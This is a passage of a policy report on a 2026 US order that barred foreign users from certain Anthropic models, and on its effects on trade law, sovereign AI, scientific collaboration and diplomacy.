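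The main promises in GATS concern market access. Each member publishes a schedule of the sectors it will open to foreign suppliers and any limits it will keep. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that US laws against online gambling amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American promise to let in foreign suppliers, in this case from Antigua. If India had promised to open computer services and then blocked Claude, the United States could bring a similar case. But if the United States blocks Indians from using Claude, India has no promise to rely on, because the American schedule lists what the United States will let in.

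GATS also requires each member to treat services and suppliers from all other members equally. The June order treated every foreign country the same, so it would probably have complied. A later order that let British companies use a model but excluded Indian ones might not. The rule does not protect the Indian companies as customers of the model, but some of them also supply services. A software firm in Bengaluru could argue that the order put it at a disadvantage against a British rival selling to the same American bank. That argument seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

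### The security exception

A country that broke one of these promises could still invoke the GATS security exception, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations: supplying a military establishment, dealing with nuclear materials, and war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long held that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

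WTO panels have ruled both ways on security defences. In 2019 a panel considered Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, under a goods rule with almost the same wording. It held that a panel could check whether an emergency existed and whether the restriction was plausibly connected to it, then accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so the ruling never took effect.

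On the panels' reading, the June order would be hard to defend against a complaint from Canada, since there was no obvious emergency between the two countries. The US government could reply that the emergency concerned China, and that Chinese intelligence might reach the models through anyone. Either way, Canada could not expect a remedy soon enough to help a company that had lost access to its model that afternoon.

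The WTO's proposal to update countries' GATS commitments would help an American AI developer enter the Indonesian market, but would not stop the American government from making it withdraw. The WTO's 2025 World Trade Report found that countries had made only modest commitments on AI-intensive services, according to Sheng Lu Fashion's summary, *2025 World Trade Report* (2025). The report suggests that updated commitments could make AI more affordable, according to eTrade for all. WTO economists estimate that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly through growth in tradable AI services.

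### Who would lose access?

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States (Eastmoney, 2026, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*). Total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so foreign sales were about $1.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, revenue reached $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If the foreign share was still a third, customers abroad were paying about $30 million a day. Cutting them off from every Anthropic model for 19 days would have put some $570 million of sales at risk. The June order affected far less, since it covered only two models.

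Revenue understates how many people abroad depend on the models. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike 2026) reproduces company data from 2025 in which Americans accounted for only 21.6 percent of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nearly four-fifths of the use was foreign. The comparison is rough, because revenue also includes API sales, but foreigners clearly make up a much larger share of users than of revenue. A government that judged the harm of a ban by its developers' lost sales would miss much of it.

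India had the second-largest share of Claude.ai use in November 2025, at 5.8 percent, according to Anthropic. *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists Japan, the UK and South Korea next. India is also the world's largest exporter of IT services. A company in Hyderabad that uses Claude to write software for a German bank imports one service to export another. If it lost access to Claude, it could also lose customers who have never used Claude.

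Microsoft estimates how many people use any generative AI tool, including free chatbots. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures for the world, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The other figures come from Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*, Microsoft's Swiss summary and IT-Online, which report the same research.

| Place | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI, early 2026 | World rank |
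|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 1 |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 4 |
| Switzerland | 37.8% | not given |
| United States | 31.3% | 21 |
| South Africa | 23.1% | 46 |
| World | 17.8% | – |

Microsoft makes these estimates by scaling up activity on its own products to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates do not show which company's model people use, so they cannot be used to count how many people would lose access under a particular order.

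The other leading countries are Singapore, Norway and France. A ban on all foreigners would fall most heavily on countries on good terms with the United States, and would hardly affect developers in China, whom OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve.

### How dependence gives a government power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks are often lopsided, with most connections passing through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Many people had instead expected trade to restrain governments, because each country would have something to lose.

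Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

A hosted AI model can be used both to gather information about customers and to limit their access. Customers' questions, often along with their source code, contracts and plans, pass through computers that an American company controls. The June order used that control to limit access.

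But a model is easier to replace than SWIFT. A bank gains nothing by moving to a payment network that other banks do not use, whereas a law firm can change its AI supplier on its own. The firm may have to rewrite its prompts and test the new model, which takes days or weeks. Almazora reports that many of Anthropic's largest clients have no long-term contracts and could stop buying. The chokepoint therefore gives Washington less power over most customers, especially once they have arranged an alternative, and much more over a company whose work only the best model can do.

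Amazon and Google are also hubs, because they sell Anthropic's models and supply the computing power on which Anthropic runs them. Eastmoney reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through such partners. A Brazilian company that buys Claude from both Amazon and Google still depends on one developer and one government.

### When is it worth holding a model?

Suppose a foreign firm earns $200,000 a year more, after all costs, by using the best closed model than by running an open-weight model itself. If it lost access to the closed model without warning, missed deadlines and emergency repairs would cost it $1.5 million. If the yearly risk of a cut-off is *p*, the expected yearly loss is *p* × $1.5 million. That loss equals the $200,000 gain when *p* is 200,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or about 13 percent. Above that risk, the firm does better running the open-weight model.

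Most firms can use a closed model and keep an open-weight one as a backup. Suppose the firm uses the closed model for daily work and spends $40,000 a year to keep the open-weight model installed and tested. A cut-off now costs it $300,000, because staff can switch within a day or two. The table gives the expected yearly gain compared with relying on the open-weight model alone.

| Yearly risk of a cut-off | Closed model only | Closed model with a backup |
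|---|---|---|
| 2% | $170,000 | $154,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| 20% | –$100,000 | $100,000 |

With these numbers, the backup is worth its price once the risk exceeds about 3 percent, but giving up the closed model altogether makes sense only above about 53 percent. Even a firm that takes the risk seriously should therefore usually keep buying the best model and pay a little for the backup.

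One order of this kind is too little evidence to estimate the risk reliably, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that such controls could recur, last longer or cover more models (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). A firm that a $1.5 million loss would bankrupt should also insure itself at a lower risk than the averages suggest. The size of the loss matters as much as the risk, and the firm has more control over it. A translation agency could switch models within an hour, while a hospital that has built one model into its record system might need months.

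### What buyers did after June

Lawyers and commentators quickly recommended that companies find a second supplier. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check how deeply they had built the models into their tools and to plan for business continuity. It is hard to know how many companies followed this advice, because supply contracts are private and a company can announce a "multi-model strategy" without moving any work to another supplier.

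Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send API requests to many companies' models through one account, is better evidence. In the second week of September, Chinese models processed 61 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens that passed through it, or 48 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week that ended on November 22, they processed about 111 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

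The week in November was the 30th in a row in which Chinese models led on OpenRouter, so their lead began around the start of May, six weeks before Lutnick's letter, and the June order did not start it. Fear of a cut-off may have added to the lead, but lower prices and better Chinese models would explain a steady rise equally well. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and the data omits those sales. Token counts are also a poor guide to spending, because a cheap model can process far more tokens for the same money.

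Downloads show a similar preference. Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in the six months to mid-August, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The figures are from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as reported by Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. About four of the six months came before the order. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts.

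Use shifted measurably towards Chinese and open-weight models in 2026, but the available figures cannot show how much of the shift the order caused. A clearer test would compare foreign and American customers of the same provider before and after June 12. If fear of a cut-off mattered, the foreign customers should have moved more of their work elsewhere than the American customers did.

### What sovereign AI costs

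Governments were also pursuing sovereign AI before the order. In early 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed India, France, South Korea, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia among the countries developing their own models. Ng noted that the United Arab Emirates had just launched an open model, K2 Think. He blamed American policy more broadly for this push, including tariffs, financial sanctions and the chip limits of January 2025.

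*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) lists announcements of £100 million for AI research in the UK in February 2024, $40 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund that March, and 200 billion euros from the European Union in 2025. These figures are not comparable because the Saudi money was for investment in foreign as well as domestic developers, and the EU expected private investors to provide most of its total. The announcements are also weak evidence of how many chips anyone has installed or whether ministries use the resulting models.

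Frontier developers spend far more. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so the British sum would have covered about six days of it. It has since committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, according to Almazora. Much of that will pay for running models for customers, and a national model with fewer users would need less of that. Even so, Aaronson seems right that most countries cannot match the leading spenders. Aaronson also says that most have not tried.

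Aaronson's larger worry is that rich countries will pursue what the economist Joan Robinson called beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Subsidies that exclude foreign firms may fit that description. The June order fits it poorly, because it also took a product away from Americans and reduced an American developer's sales. It affected trade mainly by creating uncertainty.

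Sovereignty costs much less if it means being able to run a model rather than train the best one. Ng argued that a country can secure its access by using and contributing to open-source AI, just as it uses Linux without controlling it. Someone in the country has to keep the weights, rent or buy enough chips, and employ people who can adapt the model. The country still depends on foreign chips, for which Ng saw no good substitute. But chips already in the country will keep working until they wear out, even if the maker's government later restricts exports.

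### Washington is also trying to sell

While the Commerce Department was restricting two models, it was also responsible for promoting American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

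The programme and the controls can be consistent. A government may reasonably promote ordinary AI and withhold a dangerous capability, as it promotes civilian aircraft and restricts fighter jets. But aircraft buyers know in advance which planes need a licence, whereas Fable's buyers learned that it was restricted only when it was shut down.

Packages under the programme must still comply with export controls, so joining it does not protect a customer from another letter. Suppose Kenya buys a package built around a closed American model. If Commerce later restricts that model, Kenya may be left with an expensive data centre and software that no longer works. It could still run a Chinese open-weight model on the chips, unless the terms of sale forbade it. If it did so, the US government would have helped pay for a customer's move to a Chinese competitor.

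It could avoid this by promising customers of the programme advance notice before it restricts a model, or continued use of the version they have already built on. Such a promise would give up some of the speed that makes "is informed" letters attractive. But it would probably increase sales more than another loan guarantee would, because a guarantee lowers the price of the package but not the risk of losing access to it.

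### Is it enough to buy from several suppliers?

In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, Ito (2026), who chairs the Tokyo company Sakana AI, argues that countries should make sure they can switch among AI models instead of trying to build their own frontier models. Ito points out that a model that leads the world today may be ordinary within months, so even tens of billions of dollars may buy only a brief success. If a country's companies can move among several models, a ban on any one of them does little damage, and foreign governments have less reason to impose it.

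Kohli (2026), who heads an alliance of Indian start-ups, drew the opposite conclusion two days after the order. In *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, Kohli argued that countries needed to train, host and govern their own models because a single directive in one jurisdiction could switch off a capability that a country had come to depend on.

The disagreement depends largely on whether suppliers would cut off access at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 percent chance of cutting off access in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so that year is 1 percent. If the likely cause is a general order to all American developers, the chance is close to 10 percent, and a contract with the second supplier adds very little protection.

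Events in June gave some support to each side. The order named only Anthropic, so customers who also had an OpenAI account could still use OpenAI's models. But two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners. For several days, a foreign company with both accounts could use each developer's older models but not its newest.

A Chinese supplier makes a simultaneous cut-off less likely, because Washington and Beijing would both have to act. They might do so in a war over Taiwan, which would also stop most deliveries of advanced chips. Only models already running on local computers would then be safe. The risk of such a war is the best reply to Ito, but it is a much stronger argument for keeping a copy of a good open-weight model than for Kohli's demand that every country train its own.

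If the time horizon of frontier models kept doubling every four months and no new open models appeared, a downloaded model would fall behind by a further factor of eight within a year. A hospital or tax office would still have plenty of time to reorganise its work, but a country competing with others in software or drug design would be at a disadvantage sooner.

Some users have a different reason to hold a model. A defence ministry that sends its intelligence reports to a foreign provider has to worry about who can read them, even if its access never fails. Ito accepts that a country loses some political autonomy when it relies on outsiders to analyse its most sensitive information. Using more suppliers makes this worse, since each sees some of the reports.

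## What do limits on access do to scientific research and collaboration?

When a chemistry group in Toronto loses access to an American AI model, it loses a tool, as a bank would. But its work also depends on collaboration with colleagues in other countries and on methods that others have published, and limits on access can reduce both.

### The June shutdown as an experiment

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days, everyone who used it had to switch to another model, for reasons unrelated to their own work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used this forced switch to estimate how much Fable had been helping programmers. Programmers are not typical researchers, but they leave a detailed public record on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can note in that record which model it used.

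Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted within a week. The study compared changes in that rate with those among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable, to cancel out anything that affected everyone on the same day. Having Fable raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The Fable users also did not slow down during the shutdown, when they each opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. They named Fable in 82 percent of their pull requests during its first three days, but in only 27 percent during the two weeks after it came back.

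The acceptance rate had little room to rise, because people had accepted about 93 percent of this group's pull requests before Fable came out. In a sample of 2,019, the person who accepted the change was its author 95 percent of the time, so the rate shows whether developers were satisfied with their own code and is weak evidence of its quality.

Everyone in the study could also use Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable on a programming benchmark. Hua therefore measured what people lose when they do everyday programming with the second-best model. That is a fair test of the June order's effect on most users, but it is much less informative about researchers whose problems only the best model can solve. Such problems are probably more common in research than in everyday programming.

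### Italy without ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists have studied this ban several times, with conflicting results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program, and the figure covers only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4 percent of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not measurably fall.

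The two economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The economists found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who were only a little slower at routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and beginners had trouble noticing.

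Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent, and novices lost the most productivity. This study deserves more weight than one covering only a few days in predicting the effects of a lasting ban, because software projects take longer than that to slow down noticeably, and people spend some of those days looking for a way around the ban. But a longer study also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the results.

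None of these papers can show what Italy would lose from a ban today. In 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered questions, and GitHub Copilot, a separate AI tool that completes code, stayed available throughout the ban. By 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using such agents in early January. These engineers completed more pull requests than similar engineers who never used the agents, and the gain had not faded by the end of April. An order that removed every such tool would probably do much more harm than the Italian ban or the loss of Fable alone.

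### Losing a model in the middle of a study

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adopting language models was associated with 36 to 60 percent more preprints (papers posted before peer review), depending on the repository. The increase was smaller, at 24 to 46 percent, for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. People who write in a second language seem to benefit more than others, so banning foreign users would take this help away where it is needed most.

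These figures probably overstate the harm such a ban would do. Scientists who adopt new tools early may be more ambitious, and would then have published more anyway. Many models, including open-weight ones that no government can withdraw, can also correct a paragraph of English. And more papers need not mean more knowledge. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) questions the larger claims. It examined about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025, all older than Fable.

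Withdrawing a model can also disrupt a study that is already under way. Suppose a sociologist in Lyon had used Fable to sort 8,000 of 10,000 interview answers into categories by the evening of June 12. Another model would sort the answers a little differently, so she could not simply use it for the last 2,000. She would have to wait, without knowing for how long, or sort all 10,000 again with another model. Nobody else could have repeated her work with Fable during the 19-day withdrawal.

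*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes how scientists now use models to design studies, run experiments, and draft and review papers. It cites the Fable shutdown and recommends that each country consider building its own AI so that its science can continue. That seems to be more than the sociologist needs. If she used a saved copy of an open-weight model, she would be safe from export orders and from developers retiring old models, which happens much more often.

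### Scientists who got in anyway

A ban takes away a tool only if people obey it or cannot get around it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. They trained a classifier to tell thousands of old abstracts from versions ChatGPT had polished, partly by words such as "delve" that ChatGPT overused, and then applied it to new preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of preprints from China, compared with 11 percent from countries where its use was legal. China's first major chatbot did not open to the general public until the end of that month.

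Chinese use was presumably higher because scientists who have to write in a foreign language had more reason to want ChatGPT, not because of the ban. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still slightly higher in those without legal access. OpenAI's block therefore seems to have stopped few of the scientists who wanted help with their writing. They could get around the block by buying an account, a foreign phone number or a connection through another country.

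The classifier detects help with wording an abstract, which takes one or two requests. A biologist who wants an agent to analyse data for a week needs a reliable paid account and would be much easier to notice. Identity checks have also become stricter since 2023. The study is good evidence that a country block works badly for an ordinary chatbot, but weak evidence about a model like Mythos 5.2, for which applicants have to show documents.

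### What a nationality rule does to a research team

The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, and American AI laboratories employ many people from abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), studies of the top AI papers found that authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI research as authors from the United States. If so, authors from the United States account for at most half of that research, and less once researchers from India, Europe and elsewhere are counted. These studies classify researchers by origin rather than immigration status, and many have probably since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

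Even when foreign nationals are a modest share of a laboratory's staff, most teams include at least one. If a fraction *q* of the staff are foreign persons in the legal sense, and people join teams at random, the chance that a team of *n* has none is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of foreign persons | Team of 3 | Team of 6 | Team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
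| 50% | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |

At a laboratory where three people in ten are foreign persons, only about one in eight six-person teams could let every member use the restricted model. The others would have to divide the work by nationality or stop using the model. A team could ask its American members to type everyone's questions, but if the government regards some answers as controlled technology, showing them to a Canadian colleague would be an export. Most teams would probably switch to a weaker model that everyone could use, as Fable's users did, so Americans would also lose a tool the rule allowed them to use.

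Lutnick's second letter allowed foreign employees of the organisations on its list to use Mythos 5, so those organisations avoided this problem. Universities that were not on the list still faced it. American export law does not control a university's published research, but that exclusion does not give its scientists the right to use someone else's model.

### What happened to Chinese scientists in America

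In the longer term, limits on access may lead researchers to stop working together, or to stop coming to the country that imposes the limits. Evidence comes from the worsening relations between the United States and China since the mid-2010s, which affected scientists well before anyone restricted an AI model. According to NBER's *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students*, these tensions included hostile political rhetoric, trade barriers and federal investigations of Chinese American scientists suspected of espionage or theft.

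*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to measure the effects of rising tensions between the United States and China. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, and their rate of departure rose by 10 percent. Scientists in China cited American research less, while American scientists cited Chinese research about as often as before.

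Citations changed even though a Chinese chemist could read American journals as easily as before. Scientists learn which papers matter partly from the people they know, so losing contact can reduce the flow of knowledge even when every document stays available. Supporters of the investigations wanted to keep valuable know-how in the country, but departures increased.

Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* summarises a 2022 paper by Jia, Roberts and colleagues about investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. In the fields most affected by the investigations, the United States and China both published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world. Scientists said in interviews that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and that they had lost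 talented people and access to laboratories and equipment as a result. The pandemic disrupted some fields more than others in 2020, so the investigations may not explain the whole decline.

Both studies cover science in general, not export controls, and an investigation that could end a career is much more frightening than losing access to a chatbot. The studies are still relevant to AI because the damage spread well beyond the people under investigation. A student in Wuhan who is choosing between Stanford and Zurich will notice that an American order bars foreigners, even if she doesn't read it.

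### Are American and Chinese AI researchers drifting apart?

Measured by joint papers, American and Chinese AI researchers have never worked together more. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 AI papers with authors from both countries in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560.

But both countries' output was growing rapidly, so one would expect more joint papers even if researchers had become less interested in working together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) adjusts for this using nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the number of joint papers for each pair of countries with the number expected by chance, given how much each country collaborates overall. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and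 only 52 with Tunisia. But the papers with France made up 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers and only 5 percent of Italy's, so France matters more to Tunisia than it does to Italy.

By this measure, the United States and China have been moving apart since 2000. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland have done the reverse. France, Canada, Japan and a few others have grown closer to both. The data end before October 2022, when the United States imposed its main chip controls, so those controls cannot have started the separation.

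More recent figures point in the same direction but are less thorough. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the international share of machine-learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and linked this to less collaboration between China and the United States. The journalist Will Knight used an AI tool to sort the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, he reported that 141 were collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

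In Chinese science as a whole, 20 percent of papers published in 2023 had a foreign co-author, the lowest share in a decade, according to Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*. Some of this may reflect China's size, since researchers find more good partners at home as their country trains more scientists.

The movement of people has changed more sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year. Arrivals still exceeded departures, but the twelve-month average of the gap shrank from a peak of about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The data leave out people living in China, so they cannot show whether Chinese researchers are staying away, and they cannot separate the effect of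 visa policy from that of better jobs elsewhere. Even the peak gap was small compared with the report's total of 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so arrivals could fall for years before a country's total workforce shrank noticeably.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS published a rule for its 2026 conference that barred papers from any institution under US sanctions. The conference's organiser, a foundation in California, said US law required this. NeurIPS had previously refused papers only from a narrower group of sanctioned institutions. The new rule would have excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that people were unsure how much the rule would restrict researchers at these institutions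 from editing and reviewing papers.

Chinese scientists reacted within days. Senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, a much larger body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. The change to evaluations may have been the more serious threat, because scientists publish where it helps their careers.

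NeurIPS withdrew the rule on March 27 and apologised, saying it had issued the rule in error, Baptista reported for Reuters. Stanford HAI counted 41 papers from China among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Without its Chinese authors, the conference would be a much worse guide to the field, for Americans as well.

The rule lasted four days and seems never to have kept out a paper, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found the backlash still spreading through Chinese universities three weeks later. No official had ordered the rule. It came from a foundation's cautious reading of sanctions law. A university lawyer could easily read an order like Lutnick's the same way and keep foreign students off more models than the order named.

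### How much do developers still publish?

AI developers once described their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open source for four. Developers publish model weights more often than training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

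Companies produced 87 of those 95 models and universities produced one. University researchers usually publish their methods because their careers depend on papers, but a company that spends billions on a model has an incentive to keep its methods secret, as Romer's theory of partly excludable knowledge would predict. Developers were already releasing most notable models without their training code by 2023, well before the American order or the Chinese draft catalogue.

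Export law, if anything, encourages developers to publish their methods, because the American rules and the Chinese draft both exempt published methods. But developers fear their competitors more than they fear licensing officials, so relaxing export rules would do little to make methods circulate more freely. A government that wanted this would have to fund open research or require companies to disclose more.

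Open-weight models partly make up for this secrecy, because researchers can study the finished model even if they do not know how its developer made it. Of the NeurIPS papers that Knight examined, 106 from China used Llama, a family of models whose weights the American company Meta publishes. American researchers now depend on Chinese models too, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. An American who wants to study the inside of a model close to the frontier will probably download one from Beijing or Hangzhou.

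### Published results from an unpublished model

A developer can also keep a model to itself and publish the model's results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

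Outsiders gain a good deal from such a release. A mathematician in Hanoi can use a new theorem for free on the same day as one in Princeton. She can check the proof herself instead of trusting OpenAI. About 45 percent of the papers, or some 325, came with code that lets a computer check the proofs, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-verified mathematics.

A mathematician who can read OpenAI's released results but cannot use the model might spend a year proving the same theorem under a slightly weaker assumption, while someone at OpenAI might get it with one more prompt. OpenAI chose the problems, and the release covered fewer than one in ten of them. If hers was not on the list, the release did not help her directly. Mathematicians also learn a lot from knowing which approaches fail, but unless OpenAI publishes the unsuccessful attempts, only its own staff can learn from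 them.

Nationality made no difference here, because American universities did not have the model either. The loss should also be temporary if public models catch up within months, as they have recently. A theorem is just as useful to an engineer if someone proves it half a year later. The delay matters much more to a doctoral student who has spent three years on one of the 372 problems, because by the time she gets a model that could have helped her, somebody else has already published the answer.

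### When the answer itself is dangerous

Publishing results while withholding the model works well for mathematics because a proof rarely hurts anyone. It works badly when the result itself is dangerous, such as a method of making a virus more contagious or a working attack on a hospital's computers. This danger is the strongest argument for limiting what models will do in biology and cybersecurity, even for researchers, because an epidemic can't be undone, whereas a chemist who loses a tool for a month can catch up.

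Filters on dangerous subjects inconvenience many honest people for each dishonest one they stop. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology, and ten come from people who want to cause harm. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will probably stop all ten, but it will also refuse about 10,000 harmless questions, or a thousand for each dangerous one. That is clearly worth it if one of the ten could have helped to start an epidemic, but probably not if the questions are about ordinary software bugs.

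For the same million questions, a ban on foreigners would block every biologist in Europe while still letting an American who wanted to cause harm get answers. Defenders of a ban can reasonably argue that clever users get past filters, so a government may want a second barrier against hostile states. A list of approved institutions would provide one without excluding foreign scientists as a class.

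Most scientists lose very little to filters on particular subjects, since Fable 5.2 does almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on research tasks. The filters mainly hinder people who study the dangers the filters are meant to prevent. A virologist in Dakar who works on outbreaks will get refusals in the field where she needs help, and a company in San Francisco that has never heard of her laboratory would have to decide whether to trust it. Many governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and a developer could accept such a licence as evidence instead of assessing each laboratory itself.

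## What do limits on access do to diplomacy?

When the United States barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the European Union had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic presumably wanted to serve its European customers again, but only the Commerce Department could allow it.

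Access to a model is a convenient bargaining tool because a government can easily grant it to one country, refuse it to another, and reverse either decision within hours. But access to any one model loses much of its bargaining value once an open-weight model catches up.

The US government kept some of this power after it lifted the June order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's explicit approval for their lists of partners, which they had previously chosen themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts may be true if companies ask for approval because they fear another order.

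### How allies reacted in June

The order treated countries that share intelligence with the United States like any other foreign country. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

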